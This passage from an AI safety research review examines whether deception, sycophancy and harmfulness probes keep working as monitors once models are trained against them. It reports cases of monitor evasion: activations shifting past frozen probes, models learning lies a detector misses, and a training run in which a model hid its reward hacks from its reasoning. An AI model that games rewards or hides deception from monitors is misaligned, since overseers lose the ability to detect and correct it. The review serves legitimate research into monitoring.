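No published study seems to measure a sycophancy or deception monitor before and after an arbitration edit while the edited model writes its own replies. In the nearest result, Pandey found that removing the sycophancy direction weakened Mistral-7B's separation of true and false statements only after the model had been trained against sycophancy. In Gemma-2-2B, the same removal after such training shrank the separation by 54%. An edit's effect on a related signal can therefore depend on the model's earlier training. However, Pandey measured the size of the separation, not a monitor's recall or false positive rate.

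To test this directly, researchers would fit a probe on the unedited model and set its threshold on ordinary chat. They would then apply several edits, such as steering, silencing opinion heads and pruning, at strengths that leave enough sycophantic or deceptive replies to study. With 200 such replies, they could estimate a recall of 80% to within about 6 percentage points. They would have to label the edited model's replies afresh, because an edit can turn a lie into an honest answer or the reverse.

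*The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends scoring one frozen direction across conditions and reporting it beside refit probes before treating a difference as a change in the model's representation. Four readings of the edited model's replies would separate the possible causes of a failure:

| Reading | What a drop in performance would indicate |
|---|---|
| Frozen probe, original threshold | The total loss if nobody adjusts the monitor |
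| Frozen probe, threshold reset on ordinary chat | A loss that a constant shift can't explain |
| Refit probe | Less linearly readable information at that layer |
| Frozen probe on an unedited copy reading the same replies | An effect of the changed text |

The researchers should also run a fixed set of replies through both the edited and unedited models to see how the edit changes the activations when the text stays the same. Random vectors that cause similar changes to unrelated text would control for general disruption. The replies that remain deceptive after an edit may also be unusual cases that were already hard to detect. To check this, the researchers could compare the unedited model's scores on prompts where the edit worked and prompts where it failed.

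## Training experiments: whether the reading survives optimization against it

A developer can also use a probe's score to train the model. If a deception probe works, an obvious step is to penalize every reply it flags. But training could lower the score without removing the deception, and the probe would then no longer work as a monitor. This would be a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target.

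### How a probe stops measuring

Suppose training adds a penalty of

max(0, 1 + s)

for each token, where s = w·h + b is the probe's score and a positive score indicates deception. The penalty disappears once the score falls to −1. Training can achieve this by making the replies honest. It can also achieve it by moving the activations along −w, the direction in which the score falls fastest, while the replies stay the same.

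In the earlier worked example, deceptive replies scored +1 on average. If training lowers every score by 2, the average deceptive reply scores −1 and incurs no penalty. As with steering, the AUROC stays the same, but recall at the original threshold falls from 97.7% to 2.3%. In effect, training has built a steering vector into the weights, chosen for its effect on the probe rather than on behavior.

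The risk depends on which activations the probe reads and when it reads them. Researchers have tried four designs.

| Design | What the probe reads | How scores could improve without better behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | The changing model | Activations cross a fixed boundary |
| Continuously updated probe | The changing model, with the probe refit after each step | The two classes become harder for any such probe to separate |
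| Probe on a frozen copy | The original model, as it processes the new model's text | The text changes in ways the original model represents as acceptable |
| Probe as labeler | Candidate replies, before training | The model learns from the pairs the probe labeled wrongly |

It also matters whether the training algorithm can work backward through the probe. With a direct penalty it can, because the derivative of s with respect to h is w, which tells the optimizer exactly how to change the activations. Common reinforcement learning methods instead treat the score as a number R attached to a finished reply, and update the model along

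R · ∇ log p(reply).

This makes high-scoring replies more likely, but it contains no term for how changing the activations would change the score. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, concludes that under such methods a probe penalty gives the model an incentive only to write different text, not to disguise its activations.

The experiments used coding tasks where a model could cheat by hard-coding the answers to tests. Activations drifted until the detector stopped responding to some deceptive replies, but this happened with or without the penalty. A frozen probe can therefore fail after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if nobody trained against it. Training could produce honest models when the penalty and the tie to the original model were both strong enough.

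### Frozen and updated probes on the same task

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from ETH Zurich and two institutes in Tübingen, compares frozen and updated probes directly. Probe scores were the only signal for better behavior. At each step the model wrote new replies, a probe scored every token, and the optimizer adjusted small add-on matrices to reduce

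L = L_probe + β·L_KL.

L_probe is the average of the penalty above. L_KL measures how far the model's predictions on harmless instructions have moved from the original model's, and β sets the weight of L_KL.

The comparison used two models that comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusal direction the researchers had removed. With a frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero. But harmful compliance, measured by a standard score from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 in every model and with every kind of probe. Much as in the worked example, the activations for harmful and harmless replies shifted together toward the "harmless" side and stayed separable.

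In the updated version, the researchers refit the probe after every step by running the same labeled texts through the changed model. A uniform shift then has no lasting benefit, because the probe's boundary moves too. Harmful compliance fell substantially, and the probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees during training.

Although the replies improved, the trained models almost never refused outright. Asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Other replies, particularly from Mistral, were garbled. A probe can mark what a reply should avoid, but it doesn't specify what a good reply would contain. It can also keep flagging harmless text. In another of these recipes, a newly fitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

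Removing the refusal direction, one of the edits described earlier, had little effect on the new behavior. It raised ordinary Llama 3's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the models trained with updated probes by only −0.03 to +0.07. The effect was probably small because these models rarely refused even before the edit.

### Honesty on MASK

The same researchers trained Qwen3-14B against dishonesty probes at 16 layers. The labeled examples came from the part of Liars' Bench in which the model is instructed to lie. They then tested the model on 100 MASK prompts, which pressure a model to contradict its beliefs.

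Training with one updated linear probe per layer raised the model's honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63. The researchers also tried sets of several probes per layer, counting a token as dishonest if any probe in the set fired. The score reached 0.70 with a nonlinear set and 0.75 with a linear set. The trained models stayed close to the original in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, and their replies remained coherent. For example, the original model agreed to write that *T. rex* was a hoax, whereas a trained one challenged the premise.

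The researchers chose the best checkpoint by its score on these same 100 prompts, which probably inflates the results a little. With so few prompts, each score is uncertain by about 9 points either way, so the ranking of the three probe designs could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise from 0.47. The evidence that frozen probes fail comes from the harmfulness experiments, so it is less certain how much of the gain in honesty depended on updating the probes.

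### What "monitorability" measured

The paper's title claims that monitorability survives. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as how far monitors can catch a particular system. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) defines it as how well we can identify aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Both definitions concern what a system does.

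In the training study, the researchers fitted new linear probes after training and tested only whether the probes could separate labeled honest and dishonest texts. The table gives the best AUROC at any layer of Qwen3-14B.

| Test examples | Original model | Trained with a single probe per layer | Trained with a nonlinear set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Lies in a game of persuasion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
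| MASK | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Training barely reduced any of these figures, which is good evidence that it did not erase the distinction between honest and dishonest text. But on MASK, the benchmark that shows the gain in honesty, the AUROC was only 0.73 even before training, far below the roughly 0.9 that Pandey considers necessary for a deployed monitor. Even the most honest of the trained models fell short of honesty on about a quarter of the MASK prompts, and a probe this weak would not reliably detect those cases.

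Refitting also requires labeled examples from the changed model. These were easy to get here because the researchers could reuse prepared texts, and lies told on instruction are easy to label. But a model that still deceives after training may do so in ways the old examples don't cover. Researchers would then have to find and label examples of that deception before they could fit a probe to it, even though the probe was meant to find them.

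Even MASK doesn't fully test for unprompted deception, because its prompts push the model toward a lie. An AUROC of 0.98 on instructed lies is still weaker evidence about unprompted deception.

### Letting a probe label preferences

A probe can influence training by selecting the training data. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They used a linear probe to pick the least and most toxic replies to each comment, then trained the model with DPO to prefer the least toxic one. In a comparison run, a text classifier picked the replies instead.

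They also trained a model to imitate toxic comments while adding a frozen probe's estimate of toxicity to the training loss as a penalty. This method might suit a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered web text without picking up its tone.

After training, they measured the AUROC of the probes used in training, of probes fitted beforehand but held out of training, and of probes refit to the trained model. Before this training, the model gave toxic replies 22% to 23% of the time.

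| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Refit probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier labels | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe labels | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes label | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, one probe as penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
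| Imitation, ten probes as penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Surprisingly, training on a classifier's judgments, with no probe involved, appears to have damaged the probes more than training on the probes' own judgments did (first row). If this result held up, keeping probes out of training would not be enough to protect them. Pandey's experiment is evidence against it, because ordinary preference training there hardly changed how well probes transferred.

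These are single runs, and Wehner and Fritz call the results noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 35% and 38% is three replies. A less toxic model also produces fewer toxic replies for fitting and testing probes, which probably makes the AUROC figures less stable.

Their explanation is also doubtful. They suggest that probe-labeled DPO rewards the model for keeping the features that the probe reads, because the model must distinguish the preferred replies from the rejected ones. But the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of the two replies, whether a probe or a classifier labeled them, so the model gets both kinds of labels in the same form.

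The penalty results are easier to interpret. The probes used as penalties lost a little accuracy, while refit probes did not, which is consistent with the scores shifting but mostly keeping their order. Wehner and Fritz can't tell whether probe-labeled DPO removed toxic processing or only toxic output. They chose toxicity for convenience, because a reader can see it in the text, and deception would be a harder test.

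Probes can also select training data. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) uses a probe on a frozen model to predict whether a call to a software tool will be correct, and filters training examples with those predictions. It reports AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.99 across model sizes, before and after fine-tuning, but the probe becomes less accurate outside the dataset and model it was fitted to.

### When lie detectors in training produce honesty

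Labeling by probe can go badly wrong if the other labelers, human or automated, prefer a pleasing lie. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied this case with 65,000 examples, each pairing a truthful reply with one that contradicts the prompt. They fitted a linear detector on 5% of the data and used it to label the rest. They scored a truthful reply 1, a lie the detector caught −1, and a lie it missed 2. These scores simulate reviewers who prefer a deceptive answer unless a warning from the detector prompts them to check more closely.

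If the detector catches a share p of lies, and the model can't influence which ones, a lie is worth on average

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p.

This is less than 1 whenever p exceeds one third, so even a mediocre detector should give honesty the higher expected reward. In practice, the outcome depended heavily on how the model learned from the labels. The table shows three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model writes several replies to each prompt, and a reward model trained on the labels scores them. DPO trains the model only on the fixed pairs.

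| Training method | Detector recall when labeling | Replies that were lies afterward |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, models lied in more than 85% of replies once the detector's recall fell below about 75%, far above the one-third that the simple calculation suggests. Training must have taught them which kinds of lie the detector missed. With DPO, lying stayed below 25% of replies at realistic levels of recall and rose gradually as recall fell. DPO models never try out replies of their own during training, so they have little opportunity to learn which lies the detector misses.

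The third factor was how strongly training tied the model to its starting point. GRPO maximized the reward minus β times the KL divergence from an earlier version of the model. With a recall of about 70%, a small β led to undetected lies in around 90% of replies, while a large β reduced lying to nearly zero. With a recall of about 90%, β mattered much less.

Given these results, a developer who uses one detector for both monitoring and training should probably set a separate threshold for each. In the earlier example of rare deception, a monitor needed a false positive rate of about 0.1% for half of its alerts to be correct. Cundy and Gleave's detector had a recall of about 68% at that rate, compared with 91% at a false positive rate of 1%. The stricter threshold would suit a monitor, but in training it would fall in the range where GRPO produced models that lied.

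The evasion was incomplete because many lies from the model in the second row scored below the training threshold but well above truthful replies. A lower threshold could still have caught them, though with more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend detector recall above 90%, training on fixed examples, strong regularization toward a trusted model, and additional monitors that aren't used for labeling.

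The exact tipping point is specific to this dataset and reward. The detector also had an advantage, since its fitting data resembled the data it later labeled. Larger models may allow more accurate detectors but may also find gaps in those detectors from fewer examples. Cundy and Gleave note that recent reasoning models are trained with ever smaller values of β.

There is less direct evidence on sycophancy. Cundy and Gleave cite work by Papadatos and Freedman, who included a sycophancy probe in the score used to choose among several candidate replies and got less sycophantic answers. Choosing among replies optimizes against a probe less strongly than many rounds of training do.

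### Reading a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire trained Gemma 3 12B to correct hallucinations, or false claims, in its own long factual answers. One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model writes a correction or a retraction. Other probes score the attempt, and reinforcement learning rewards high scores.

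During training, the grading probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text. Changes to the new model's activations can't affect the grade unless they change its text. Goodfire's own account, *Features as Rewards*, calls this "not fighting gradient descent".

Hallucinations fell by 58%, mostly because of the monitoring system around the model. The trained model's own answers accounted for 10 percentage points of the drop. Inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it accounted for another 35 by making later errors less likely, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13. Inserting the untrained model's corrections already gave a reduction of about 25% through the same indirect effect. The probes' main advantage was price. Grading the first 300 steps with them cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for a large language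 model with web search.

The probes kept working on the trained model. When the grading probes chose the best of 32 corrections, the success rate was essentially the same whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model. This comparison came from one training run and tests how the probes rank corrections, not any fixed threshold. The probe that flags false claims, which played no part in the reward, had 85% precision but 56% recall on the trained model.

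Goodfire concludes that changing behavior was far easier for the model than changing its representations. The frozen copy made this likely, since the model would have earned no reward for disguising its activations. The model could still have learned to write text that misleads the probe. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations, and some of their models still learned to tell lies that it missed. The outcomes may differ because Goodfire's reward did not favor undetected errors over good corrections. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimization could change their result.

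A developer could also keep the frozen copy after training and apply the monitor to it, but this would require running two models. The copy's activations for a given text would stay the same, although the trained model might produce different text.

### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

A model may also disclose what it is doing in its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

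The shortcuts were reward hacks, solutions that earn a high grade without doing the task properly. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have increased from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while hacking increased.

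Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it in the other run. The comparable run was small and did not produce a public model.

This evidence is about text and may not apply to activations. A model can leave a word out of its reasoning and still take the shortcut, but it may need to represent a falsehood internally in order to write it. Reinforcement learning also directly changes which sentences a model is likely to write in its reasoning. The case does show how quickly a readable signal can stop tracking behavior when training penalizes the signal.

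Internal readings will be more valuable if models become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI expects this to happen as models become more capable, partly because reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. Developers would then have fewer alternatives if training makes their probes unreliable.

### Whether developers should train on internal readings at all

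The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training an AI with interpretability techniques "the Most Forbidden Technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes this warning alongside one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect. The argument is for keeping a test separate from training. If developers train only on a model's outputs, they can still inspect its internals to check whether the improvement is real. If they also train on the internal signal, a clean reading could mean either that the model is honest or that it has learned to hide its dishonesty.

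Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues that researchers should study such training. All training optimizes an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle to allow training on behavior but forbid training on activations. Some goals may be easier to specify in terms of activations, such as having the model behave well for the right reasons rather than because it has noticed it is being tested. He also doubts that current lie detectors are reliable enough to serve as the final test that Mowshowitz wants to protect. Even if training broke linear probes, other tools might still work.

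Part of the disagreement is about what laboratories should do, since Nanda does not claim that they should already train their leading models this way. Critics reply that useful techniques tend to spread before anyone has shown what they damage, and that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to use them. An independent monitor addresses this concern only if it still works after the training, and a different probe on the same activations may fail along with the first.

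Nanda suspects that regularly refitting the probe during training is riskier than freezing it, though probably also more effective. With a frozen probe, the training pressure stops once activations cross the probe's boundary, and someone can fit a new probe afterward. A refitted probe keeps tracking the signal, so the pressure continues until the behavior changes or no probe of that kind can detect it.

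*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* supports half of this. Training against frozen probes left the signal readable but didn't fix the behavior, while training against updated probes did fix it. However, the feared loss of readability hardly appeared. New probes for harmfulness reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 after training with either frozen or updated probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. When the researchers fitted a new probe from scratch after every step, the range was 0.84 to 0.90, but some later layers became harder to read.

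Those runs lasted 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, with a constant penalty for moving away from the original model. If refitting erodes the signal slowly, runs this short might not show the erosion. The researchers leave open how well their method would work under stronger optimization.
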